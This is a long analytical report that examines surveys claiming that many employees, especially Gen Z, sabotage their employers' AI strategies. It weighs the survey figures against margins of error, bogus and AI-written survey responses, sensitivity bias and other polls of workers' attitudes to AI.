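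Many employees don't know they are breaking a rule, so they aren't deliberately defying it. WalkMe's English press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), reports that 34% of workers don't know which AI tools their employer approves and that only 21% have ever been warned about AI policies.

Seventy-eight percent of the executives said they needed to discipline employees for using shadow AI, but 62% thought its risks were overstated compared with the risk of underusing AI. At least 40% must therefore hold both opinions.

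Usage logs don't depend on what people are willing to admit. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a security company Akamai recently bought, which monitors employees' use of AI at its customers' organisations. About 47% of AI conversations at those organisations used personal accounts. Of the conversations under a company email address, 14% used a personal subscription rather than the company's licence. In total, about 55% of all conversations took place outside the employer's own AI subscriptions.

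The logs count conversations, though, not people. The average user had 36 conversations, while the busiest 5% had at least 144 each, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of the total. Some employers also allow personal accounts, so using one doesn't necessarily break a rule. Akamai and LayerX both sell security products, which may have influenced the report's description of personal accounts as "a major governance visibility gap".

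The use of personal accounts also varied by product. More than 60% of ChatGPT conversations were on personal accounts, compared with under 10% for the version of Microsoft's Copilot that comes with its office software and under 2% for Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies. This is partly because people normally reach a business product through a company login. The figures still suggest that employees are content to use the company's version for some of their work, though they don't show that buying such a product would move everyone onto it.

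Writer's definition of sabotage would cover a US government official who put internal documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency into a public AI tool in early 2026. The documents weren't classified, but they weren't meant for outsiders. Akamai attributes AI data leaks mostly to routine work rather than malice, even though it has a commercial reason to make insiders sound frightening. It gives this incident as an example and describes the official as a highly trained user doing everyday analysis.

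WalkMe similarly says that workers turn to shadow AI when the gap between the approved tools and the useful ones becomes too wide. Twenty-six percent said that built-in guardrails, which keep AI within company rules, would be among the features that most improved their work. WalkMe sells a product meant to close this gap, but people who want help following the rules don't seem to be rebelling against them.

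### Why people leave AI alone

Refusal is the other main part of Writer's definition, and the evidence for it also includes a lot of behaviour with no hostile purpose. According to WalkMe's press release, 54% of workers bypassed AI tools and completed a task manually at least once in the past 30 days, and a further 33% hadn't used AI at all. WalkMe calls this "outright rejection".

*White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* story, went further. Its headline puts the share of workers refusing orders to adopt AI at 80%, and the article combines WalkMe's two groups as people who avoid or reject the technology. But the 54% includes people who use a chatbot every day and once gave up and wrote an email by hand. Much further down, Lichtenberg also notes that WalkMe doesn't regard the workers who have never used AI as resisting it. They have had the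 least training and support, and nobody has reached them yet.

The 54% may not refer to AI alone. In the full report, WalkMe writes that more than half of workers abandon their "enterprise tools" in any given month and do the work manually. "Enterprise tools" would normally include accounting and customer-records software. For a third of these workers, this is a recurring pattern. That would be about 18% of all workers, a more sensible starting point than 54% for estimating persistent avoidance.

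Workers in WalkMe's survey avoided AI mostly for practical reasons. Thirty-seven percent skip it because it interrupts their work and forces them to move data between systems by hand. A task involves nearly three applications on average, and an AI tool in one of them often has no record of what happened in the others. Of the workers who had given up on an approved tool, 30% complained that it misunderstood what they were trying to do, and 29% hadn't had enough help learning to use it. A salesperson who has to copy an email thread, call notes and discount rules into a chatbot before it can draft an offer may well be quicker without it.

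Mistrust is also a factor. Only 12% of workers were fully confident that AI tools understood the context of their work, and 40% said different tools gave them conflicting advice. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that people who resist AI "have pride in what they do" and will always find flaws in a tool when they compare it with their own work. This fault-finding is closer to real opposition, but it is useful if the flaws are real.

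Fortune reported on a June 2026 survey by Software Finder in which half of 1,005 employed Americans described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools. That is a much larger share than Writer's 29%, and these respondents chose the description themselves. But "resisting" suggests far less wrongdoing than "sabotaging", and a person can resist another new AI tool while happily using the ones they already have.

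Other figures suggest that avoidance is becoming less common. *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people published in June by the consulting firm BCG, found that 74% of frontline employees, which BCG defines as office workers who don't manage anyone, used AI at least several times a week, up from 51% a year earlier. In the US the share was 62%. In LayerX's logs, only 18% of employees used AI in a given week. The two sources cover different workplaces, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology or may overstate how often they use AI.

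Even people who like AI can avoid it deliberately. Microsoft found that 43% of the workers it calls Frontier Professionals, its most advanced AI users, intentionally do some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of everyone else.

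## How far the percentages can be trusted

The percentages in Writer's survey could be off by chance, because a different 1,200 people would have answered a little differently. Chance errors are easy to calculate, and they are too small to change the main findings. The percentages could also be wrong if some respondents lied, clicked at random or weren't who they claimed to be. These errors are much harder to measure and could be large, particularly for Gen Z.

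### What chance could explain

If Workplace Intelligence had drawn its 1,200 employees at random, the margin of error on the 29% would be about 2.6 percentage points. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. About 95 in 100 random samples give a result within that margin of the true share, so the true share would probably lie between 26% and 32%.

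The margin for Gen Z depends on how many Gen Z employees took part, which could be from about 240 to 480. The table covers both ends of that range. The number of older saboteurs is the total of 348 minus the number of Gen Z saboteurs.

| | 240 Gen Z employees | 480 Gen Z employees |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z employees counted as saboteurs (44%) | 106 | 211 |
| Margin of error on the 44% | 6 points | 4 points |
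| Older employees | 960 | 720 |
| Older employees counted as saboteurs | 242 | 137 |
| Share of older employees | 25% | 19% |
| Gap between the age groups | 19 points | 25 points |
| Margin of error on the gap | 7 points | 5 points |

The gap between Gen Z and older employees is much larger than its margin of error in both cases, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also wider than most news stories suggest, because they compare Gen Z's 44% with the overall 29%, which includes Gen Z. The better comparison is with older employees, at 19% to 25%.

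The number of Gen Z employees surveyed is probably closer to 480. The seniority chart on Writer's download page covers all respondents, so the generation chart probably does too. Few companies with at least 100 staff have top executives under 30, so nearly all the Gen Z respondents were probably employees. But 480 would make Gen Z 40% of the employees, which is surprisingly high given that half the employees are managers.

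### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The fall from 31% to 29% is too small to show a real change. The first survey covered 800 employees and the second 1,200, so the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, and the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. The lack of an increase is therefore even weaker evidence than it first appears against Writer's theory that failed strategies lead to sabotage.

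The first survey also covered fewer industries and only Americans. If Europeans sabotage less than Americans, the American rate could have risen while the overall figure stayed level. Settling this would require a 2026 figure for the US alone, which Writer's press release, download page and summary article don't include.

Some of the questions may also have changed. Writer's 2025 report gives a single figure, 42%, for executives who said that AI was tearing their company apart and had created power struggles. The 2026 report gives separate figures, 54% for AI tearing the company apart and 56% for power struggles. The rise from 42% to 54% may partly reflect a simpler question.

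The comparison fails for younger workers because the 41% from the first survey almost certainly covers millennials as well as Gen Z. Workplace Insight reported that 23% of older employees in that survey admitted to sabotage. For the two figures to average 31%, the younger group must have made up about 44% of the employees surveyed, or between 39% and 50% allowing for rounding. That is believable for millennials and Gen Z together, who made up 54% of the 2026 sample, but far too high for Gen Z alone, unless they made up a much larger share of the first survey than of the second.

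The 41% reported for 2025 combines Gen Z and millennials, so nobody outside the two firms can tell whether Gen Z's rate rose. If Gen Z's rate was 50% in 2025 and millennials' was lower, Gen Z's has since fallen to 44%. Even if the 41% described Gen Z alone, a rise of 3 points would be smaller than the margin of error on the 2026 figure.

### How the respondents were probably found

Margins of error assume a random sample, and Writer doesn't claim to have one. It gives the survey's dates, countries and eligibility rules in its press release. It doesn't explain there, on the download page or in the summary article how Workplace Intelligence found the respondents, how it removed careless and dishonest ones, or whether it weighted the answers, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the workforce. The agency's case study doesn't include these details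 either.

The respondents most likely came from opt-in panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for a reward. Nobody keeps a list of office workers who use AI, so researchers can't draw a random sample from one. Workplace Intelligence also found 1,200 top executives in under six weeks, over Christmas and New Year, which would be extremely difficult without a panel.

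In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, then head of its work on survey methods, says opt-in panels can match random samples when a poll measures all adults' opinion on a topic, such as approval of the president. But the panels have produced bad data on young adults and on fairly rare behaviour. Writer's 29% is an average over all ages, so it is safer to trust than the 44%.

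The main danger is bogus respondents, pollsters' term for people who answer without trying to be truthful so they can finish quickly and collect the reward. They tend to answer yes whatever the question. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share of Americans with that licence rounds to 0%.

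The centre also repeated questions from an opt-in poll of December 2023, in which 20% of Americans under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. It put the same wording to 5,140 members of its own panel, whom it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses, and only 3% of those under 30 agreed. Young adults' opposition to legal abortion was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in the panel. The centre had been suspicious of the opt-in poll because it measured a rare attitude in a young subgroup. Writer's Gen Z figure also concerns a young subgroup, but sabotage is rare only if it means deliberately spoiling work.

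A newer test gives a better idea of how many bogus respondents there are. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults that Pew ran in November 2024. It asked about four things that practically nobody has done:

| Claim | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Using Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist | 6% |
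| Serving on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the US built only two | 8% |
| Receiving money in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Visiting the International Space Station | 10% |

Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of these trap questions. People who said they were aged 18 to 29 were especially likely to do so. Mercer warns against concluding that young people are bad at taking surveys, because many of these respondents had probably lied about their age. Researchers want young respondents, so claiming to be young makes it easier to qualify for a survey.

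People who answer carelessly also tend to pick whichever answer comes first. Across 13 questions with answers in random order, an answer gained an average of 7 points when it came first, and 11 points among those who said they were under 30.

### How much false answers could change the results

Writer's entry rules may have made the problem worse. Employees had to use generative AI at work to take part, which would have excluded honest people who didn't use it but let in anyone who says yes to everything. If 7% of a panel always says yes and half of the others use AI at work, the people who always say yes would make up 13% of those who pass the check.

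Executives' answers could have the same problem, because anyone can claim to be a chief financial officer. If Writer's sample included many Gen Z C-suite executives, that would be a reason to doubt the sample.

False answers could account for much of the age gap, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it. Suppose that Gen Z and older employees really sabotage at the same rate, all older employees answered honestly, and every bogus respondent claimed to be Gen Z and admitted to sabotage. About 25% of the Gen Z group would have to be bogus to produce the gap in the table's first case, and about 31% in the second. These shares are higher than in most of Pew's examples. Still, young adults' opposition to abortion was 25 points higher in the opt-in poll than in the random sample, a difference as large as the widest gap in the table.

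The percentages for the more hostile acts are less trustworthy. In the first survey, about one in ten employees said they had committed acts such as tampering with performance metrics, about the same share as the Pew respondents who said they had visited the Space Station. Bogus respondents could account for nearly all of the reported tampering, but for less of the unapproved AI use, which is also common in other surveys and in companies' usage logs.

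The reliability of the percentages depends heavily on whether Workplace Intelligence, or the company that supplied the respondents, checked for false answers. In Mercer's test, removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced the share of young adults who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions from 10% to no more than 2%. It also reduced the advantage of coming first in the list from 11 points to 4 for the same age group. An automated screening service worked about as well, but it would have excluded nearly half the sample.

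Some checks on respondents make the results worse. When Mercer kept only people whose names and addresses matched a voter database, the share of young adults saying yes to nearly everything rose to 25%. Many honest people had refused to give their address, and some bogus respondents had given details that matched a real voter.

Most of this evidence is American, but Britain, one of the countries in Writer's survey, has had a similar case. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on polling by the large British firm YouGov. According to the report, monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018, and young people were returning to church. After criticism from Pew and others, YouGov re-examined its data and found fraudulent answers, and the charity withdrew the report, as Research Live's *YouGov church attendance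 report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* describes. YouGov had failed to switch on its anti-fraud checks, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). As with Writer's survey, a surprising result about young people attracted a lot of attention, but YouGov had the data re-analysed and admitted the problem.

Clients often can't tell when survey data is bad. US prosecutors charged eight people over a $10 million scheme to sell invented survey data, and a third defendant has since pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. One of the two companies involved, Op4G, sold false data from 2014 to 2023. In Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026), a psychologist who had first used Op4G more than ten years earlier describes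 learning of the fraud from a link a colleague sent. There is no sign that either company was involved in Writer's survey. But an honest agency can pass on bad data without knowing it, so Workplace Intelligence's good faith wouldn't show that the responses were real.

### Answers written by AI

AI lets dishonest respondents complete surveys faster. Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI bots, each completing 200 surveys a day at a dollar a survey, could earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month, so someone cheating there would earn about $22 a month.

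Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI agent could complete a survey without being caught. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than staying on a panel undetected. A supplier that follows its members over time can examine their devices and compare their answers across many surveys, so an agent would need a believable history. One of the five researchers who wrote the reply works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.

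The best evidence from real panels also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study the company funded of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers. Fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth supplier, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the share was about 16% of 400 responses. Before using its detection tool, Prolific tested it on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, and the tool classified all of them correctly.

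Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool. The study also used only participants with good records, so it may make the panels look cleaner than they are. But the suspicious answers were poor, and AI chatbots did much better on the same survey, which suggests that the suspicious answers came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in forms automatically.

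People also use AI to help with surveys they are taking themselves. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants said they used AI to write answers or choose between options, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. The rest said they used it to tidy up their language. Admitting to AI use could get participants removed from the panel, so the true share who use it may be higher.

AI-generated survey answers are likely to get harder to detect. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily spot simple uses of AI but do little better than guessing when an agent imitates a whole person. Combining several clues about the agent's behaviour improved the results. Workplace Intelligence finished its survey in January 2026, so agents released since then can't have affected it. False answers from people are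 the bigger worry for that survey, but AI would pose a greater risk to a third Writer survey.

### Why honest people might not admit it

People who take a survey seriously can still hide things. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) defines sensitivity bias as the share of people who say yes minus the share for whom yes is true. The result is positive when people over-report a behaviour and negative when they under-report it. In one analysis the paper cites, 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use under-reported it, but Americans overstate how often they vote.

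They argue that people distort their answers only when they have someone in mind who could learn what they said, know which answer that person would prefer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An employee who has pasted a client list into ChatGPT would probably think of their employer, and could lose their job for admitting it. How far such an employee's answer can be trusted therefore depends largely on whether they believed the survey was anonymous. Someone who filled it in on a work laptop may have doubted that it was.

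Some evidence suggests that people play down their use of AI in particular. In *Underreporting of AI use*, researchers asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that about 60% admitted to using it, while the figure for their peers was almost 90%. The students may have overestimated their classmates' use, so the gap doesn't prove that 30% were lying. But if people also play down unapproved AI use at work, Writer's figure for it is too low.

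Some people are proud of refusing AI, so they may not hide it in a survey. Blair and colleagues note that a view people hide in one social circle can be one they show off in another. Young employees whose friends dislike AI may exaggerate their resistance, while a 50-year-old manager may keep quiet about the same behaviour. Part of the age gap could therefore come from differences in what people are willing to say.

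A list experiment would make it easier for respondents to answer honestly. The researcher divides respondents into two groups at random and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "I had a video call last week". The other group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I have deliberately made AI look worse than it is". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.1, the fifth statement is true of about 10% of people. Wimbush and Dalton (1997), in *Base-Rate for Employee Theft*, used this method, among others, to estimate how many employees steal from work.

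However, list experiments are much less precise than direct questions. If respondents' totals typically vary by about one statement from the average, a list experiment with all 1,200 employees Writer surveyed would have a margin of error of about 11 points. With 240 Gen Z employees, the margin would be about 25 points, too wide to confirm the age gap. Matching the 2.6-point margin of a direct question would take more than 20,000 people.

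List experiments don't solve the problem of bogus respondents either. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the four-item list and 2.5 on the five-item list, and the 0.5 difference makes it look as if half of them had done the sensitive act. If a tenth of respondents answered this way, they could raise the estimate by as much as 5 percentage points.

Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias in direct answers is usually under 10 points, and close to zero on some subjects. They conclude that direct questions are more accurate than list experiments at the usual sample sizes, so it was reasonable for Workplace Intelligence to ask directly. But a bias of up to 10 points in either direction would matter, since the true figure could be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

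### Mistakes in the retelling

Even a sound percentage is of little use if its meaning changes when it is reported. Writer's pages are inconsistent about which countries were surveyed and whether 64% or 61% of chief executives fear for their jobs. They also attach the figure 97% to different claims. In the press release, it is the share of executives who call AI beneficial. In the summary article, it is also the share whose company introduced AI agents in the past year, and on the download page it is the share of employees who benefit from AI. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

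Other claims become stronger from one page to the next. According to the press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" that they could shut down an AI agent that was causing damage. In the article, the same 35% admit they couldn't do it immediately. The download page puts the share who can't stop such an agent at 23%.

Writer also presents an opinion as a fact. In the press release, 87% of executives say that the best AI users are at least five times as productive as employees who aren't embracing AI. The article states that these users "deliver 5X productivity gains". By Writer's own figure, they save nearly nine hours a week. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 31 is about 1.3 times as productive as they would be without AI.

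Journalists added their own mistakes, most of which make employees look more hostile. The headline of Angelo's *Fortune* story attributes Gen Z's sabotage to fear of losing their jobs, but the survey's 30% figure for that reason covers saboteurs of all ages. The story also changed performance metrics to performance reviews.

The first survey was also misreported. *AI Backlash and Sabotage Inside Companies* (Shein, 2025), the TechRepublic story that treated all sabotage as refusal to use AI, made the same mistake with the 41% for younger workers. IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes employees as tampering with "the tools' performance", which suggests they had broken the software. UC Today, a trade publication, describes the 29% from the 2026 survey as workers who "deliberately generate poor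 outputs to discredit the technology", alongside leaking data and refusing to use AI. It doesn't mention that, in the only breakdown Writer has published, at most about one employee in ten admitted to producing poor work on purpose.

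## Whether young workers resist AI more

In Writer's survey, 44% of Gen Z employees counted as saboteurs, compared with 19% to 25% of older employees. If young office workers really are about twice as likely to work against their employer's AI plans, other surveys should show some sign of it.

Many polls have asked young people about AI, but news stories often conflate disliking AI, not using it and breaking an employer's rules about it. *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026) covers all three, citing a former tech worker whose friends mostly avoid AI, a poll in which few young people feel hopeful about it, and Writer's 44% figure. These may be different people. An employee who hates AI may use it every day because their boss insists, while a colleague who loves it may break the rules by pasting client contracts into a personal chatbot account.

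Writer's report, as quoted by Tangermann, describes the 44% as sabotaging their company's AI strategy "in at least one way". This wording is the strongest sign so far that Workplace Intelligence gave people a list of acts and counted anyone who chose one or more. If so, the Gen Z figure could be high simply because young people more often do one of the common, harmless-looking acts.

### Disliking AI

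The fullest poll of young people's feelings about AI is *The AI Paradox* (2026), which Gallup produced with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. In February and March 2026, Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 from a panel it recruits at random. Eighteen percent said AI made them hopeful, down nine points in a year, and 22% said it made them excited, down 14 points. Thirty-one percent said it made them angry, up nine points. Among those with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier.

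Their mood worsened, but they used AI about as much as in 2025. Fifty-one percent used it at least weekly, and 19% never did.

The poll has no older group for comparison, and about two fifths of the respondents were still at school. It also gives reason to doubt that anger explains Writer's result. Fifty-nine percent of respondents who never used AI said it made them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Writer surveyed only employees who used AI at work, which excluded many of the angriest young people.

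*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 Americans. Forty-eight percent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49 and 38% of those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally, at 37%. In every age group, though, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

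The gap was smaller when Pew asked in June about AI in daily life. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49. In 2021, the figure was 31% for adults under 30 and 37% for all adults, so young people have gone from being less worried than average to slightly more worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) adds that most of the increase among older adults came in the first two years, while concern among the young is still rising.

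Young Americans do seem to dislike AI more than people in their thirties and forties. Bogus respondents can't easily explain the difference, because Pew recruits its panel at random. But the gap is four to nine points, much smaller than the one in Writer's survey.

### Using AI and wanting to get better at it

Young workers don't stand out for refusing to use AI. In the February survey, 41% of employed adults under 30 used chatbots for work, as did 43% of those aged 30 to 49. The shares were much lower among older workers, at 29% for ages 50 to 64 and 18% for those 65 and over.

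The talent services firm Seramount surveyed people more like those in Writer's sample. Lin (2026), in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*, reports that the June 2026 survey covered more than 1,800 US white-collar employees at companies with at least 500 workers. Respondents came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits at random. Seramount counted workers aged 29 and under as Gen Z.

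In that survey, 58% of Gen Z employees used AI in their jobs, compared with 63% of millennials, 67% of Gen X and 60% of baby boomers. The generations differed much more over whether they wanted to develop or improve their AI skills. Only 18% of Gen Z did, compared with 36% of millennials, 46% of Gen X and 43% of baby boomers.

Not wanting AI training could be a form of resistance, and Writer counts refusing it as sabotage, but some young people may feel they already know enough. Gottfried and colleagues found that 31% of adults under 30 were very or extremely confident in using chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 12% of those aged 50 to 64. Doubt about AI's usefulness is probably part of the explanation too. Thirty percent of Seramount's young respondents said AI helped them work more efficiently, compared with about half of their older colleagues.

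### Embarrassment and secrecy

Young workers also worry more about being judged for using AI. In Seramount's survey, 22% of Gen Z employees feared others would question their skills if they used it, about twice the share in any older generation. Only 27% felt comfortable acknowledging they had used AI for a task, compared with 47% to 53% of older employees.

Jessica Reif, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lin that using AI can feel especially risky for young workers because they have had less time to build a reputation as experts. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments, with more than 4,400 participants, on how using AI affects a person's reputation. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of imaginary employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI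 users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others.

However, Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the penalty was the same whatever the employee's age. The experiments therefore show a social penalty for using AI, but not a larger one for young employees. Reif argues that senior employees have a record of results to offset any doubts. That is plausible, but the participants judged imaginary employees from a few lines that included no such record.

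Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to assess identical computer code. Those who believed an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Young people may have more to lose from a bad impression, but there is no good evidence that colleagues judge them more harshly for using AI.

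Many employees also feel pressure to use AI. Lin cites a survey of 3,001 professionals by the London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti, in which 48% worried about being judged for using AI too little and 20% about being judged for using it at all.

Young workers hide their AI use only slightly more than workers overall. In a survey by the software company Slingshot, 48% of Gen Z workers (aged 18 to 28) kept their AI use quiet, compared with 45% of all employees. The reasons differed more by age. According to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, young workers feared that others would judge them or think they were cutting corners, while older ones mostly saw no need to mention it.

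Employment Hero, which sells employment software, found a larger gap when it asked about guilt. It surveyed 8,744 leaders and employees in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. In the UK, 51% of Gen Z workers said they felt guilty using AI to produce work, compared with 41% of all workers. Stan (2026), in *Why half of Gen Z feels guilty using AI at work*, advises readers to treat the figures as "a signal rather than gospel" because the company has an interest in the story.

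Guilt and secrecy about using AI are poor measures of resistance, since only people who use it can feel guilty about it or hide it. They don't measure rule-breaking either, unless the employer requires people to disclose their use. For example, a trainee who drafts emails with an approved chatbot without telling anyone is still doing what the company wants.

### Breaking the rules

The best figure on young people who defy a ban on AI comes from an October 2025 survey of nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28. About one in six had used AI after someone specifically told them not to. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania conducted the survey with Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, and *How Gen Z Uses Gen AI* (Lira, Folk and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in *Harvard Business Review*. Seventy-nine percent of respondents thought AI made people lazier, but 74% had used a chatbot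 or similar tool in the past month.

*Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) says this defiance took place at work. The Up and Up's *Good luck banning AI* gives the figure as 16% but doesn't mention work. The difference matters because many people of that age are students, who may have broken rules at school rather than at work.

If the 16% is a share of everyone surveyed, it equals at most about 22% of those who had used AI in the past month, half of Writer's 44% for Gen Z. Both figures can easily be right, because openly ignoring an instruction is much narrower than Writer's definition of sabotage. A young employee who has never heard of the company's AI policy would count toward Writer's 44% but not toward the 16%.

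Other surveys of young rule-breakers are less precise. DeRose (2025), in *Millennials and Gen Z employees are using unsanctioned AI tools at work*, reports on research by Cox Business, which sells internet services to companies. It found that employees in these generations regularly used AI agents and were reluctant to reveal how much they relied on them. HRO's *How Gen Z workers use AI at work* reports that 30% of the 1,000 full-time Gen Z employees in the US surveyed by the careers site Resume Genius said they had used AI to generate fake work to seem more productive. Faking work this way makes AI look more useful than it is, whereas Writer's most hostile saboteurs were making it look less useful.

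None of these surveys shows whether young workers break AI rules more than older ones. The Wharton-led and Resume Genius surveys included no older people, and the Cox Business research combines Gen Z and millennials into one group.

### The frontline workers who plan to quit

In December 2026, Workplace Intelligence, the research agency that also worked on Writer's survey, published a study with UKG, which sells software for personnel and payroll departments. The study covered about 7,400 frontline employees in ten countries and 1,770 executives in the US, the UK and Australia. Dunham (2026), in *Executives say AI is helping frontline workers. The workers disagree*, reports the study's finding that 58% of Gen Z workers at companies using AI planned to quit because AI had made their jobs worse.

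Writer surveyed no frontline employees, meaning people who have to do their work in person, such as nurses, shop assistants and production staff. A warehouse worker who has to follow an automated schedule also experiences AI very differently from a marketing assistant who opens a chatbot to write a slogan. Planning to leave isn't sabotage, and it doesn't necessarily show hostility to AI, since 79% of the young frontline workers said they wanted to use it if it helped them solve real problems at work.

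Young frontline workers were modestly more negative about AI than older ones. Blake (2026), in *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI*, reports that 73% of Gen Z said AI had made their job harder, compared with 65% of all frontline employees, and 86% said their company was using it the wrong way, compared with 78%. The gap was wider for those who said AI had increased their workload and burned them out, at 63% and 49%. Because the figures for all frontline employees include Gen Z, the gaps between Gen Z and older workers must be somewhat larger.

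UKG had published a more positive result four months earlier. *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (Davison, 2026) describes a UKG study of 8,200 frontline employees in ten countries, in which those who used AI on the job were less likely to report burnout. Both results could be right if companies that introduce AI also tend to be better places to work, but together they make it hard to conclude that AI is making people leave their jobs.

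Differences between countries could also look like differences between generations. In an earlier study with Workplace Intelligence, UKG found that 84% of frontline workers in India used AI, compared with 28% in the US. If the young respondents at companies using AI came disproportionately from countries like India, comparing them with everyone else would partly compare India with the US. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in Writer's survey, which covered fewer and more similar countries.

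The table sets out the main comparisons. "Sabotage" is Writer's label.

| What the survey asked about | Gen Z or under 30 | Comparison group | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disliking AI** | | | |
| Expecting AI to harm society | 48% | 39% of ages 30–49 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Being more concerned than excited | 55% | 51% of ages 30–49 | Axios |
| AI making the job harder | 73% | 65% of all frontline workers | Blake |
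| **Using AI** | | | |
| Using chatbots for work | 41% | 43% of ages 30–49 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Using AI in the current job | 58% | 67% of Gen X | Lin |
| Wanting to build AI skills | 18% | 46% of Gen X | Lin |
| **Hiding AI use** | | | |
| Keeping AI use quiet | 48% | 45% of all employees | BetaNews |
| **Breaking rules** | | | |
| Using AI when told not to | 16% | None | The Up and Up |
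| "Sabotage" | 44% | 19–25% of older employees | Writer |

Seramount's figures are the best evidence for a large generational divide, since they come from a random sample of office workers and show Gen Z far less interested in AI skills. But lack of interest is very different from sabotage, and young workers differ only slightly from their coworkers on most of the other measures.

### What else could explain the age gap

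Young employees tend to have junior jobs, and rank may matter more than age. The Center for Generational Kinetics' *National Study on Leading The Human Side of AI Adoption* found that 80% of US executives were enthusiastic about using AI in their job, compared with 68% of managers and 46% of other employees. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a similar divide in Charter's survey of 5,002 AI users. In that survey, 16.3% of employees trusted AI over their own judgment, about half the share among managers and executives. Junior work may also be easier to automate, which would give junior employees of any age a reason to resist.

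Half of the 1,200 employees Writer surveyed were managers, so the overall sabotage rate of 29% is the average of the rates for managers and individual contributors. If rank mattered but age did not, and every Gen Z respondent was an individual contributor, then individual contributors of all ages would have Gen Z's sabotage rate of 44%, and managers would have a rate of 14%.

That 30-point difference is larger than the 22-point difference between managers and employees in enthusiasm for AI, but not implausibly so. However, some Gen Z respondents were probably managers. If a fifth of them were, rank alone could explain the Gen Z figure only if the rates were 54% for individual contributors and 4% for managers, which is hard to believe. If more than about a quarter were, rank alone couldn't explain it. With a more realistic difference of 22 points between the ranks and a fifth of Gen Z in management,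 the expected Gen Z rate would be about 36%. Rank could therefore account for nearly half of the gap between 29% and 44%, but probably not all of it.

Writer could test this by comparing Gen Z individual contributors with older ones. The margin of error on the difference would be roughly 8 to 10 points, small enough to show whether a gap of 19 points or more remains. It could then use logistic regression to estimate how much age changes the odds of sabotage among people of the same rank, department and country.

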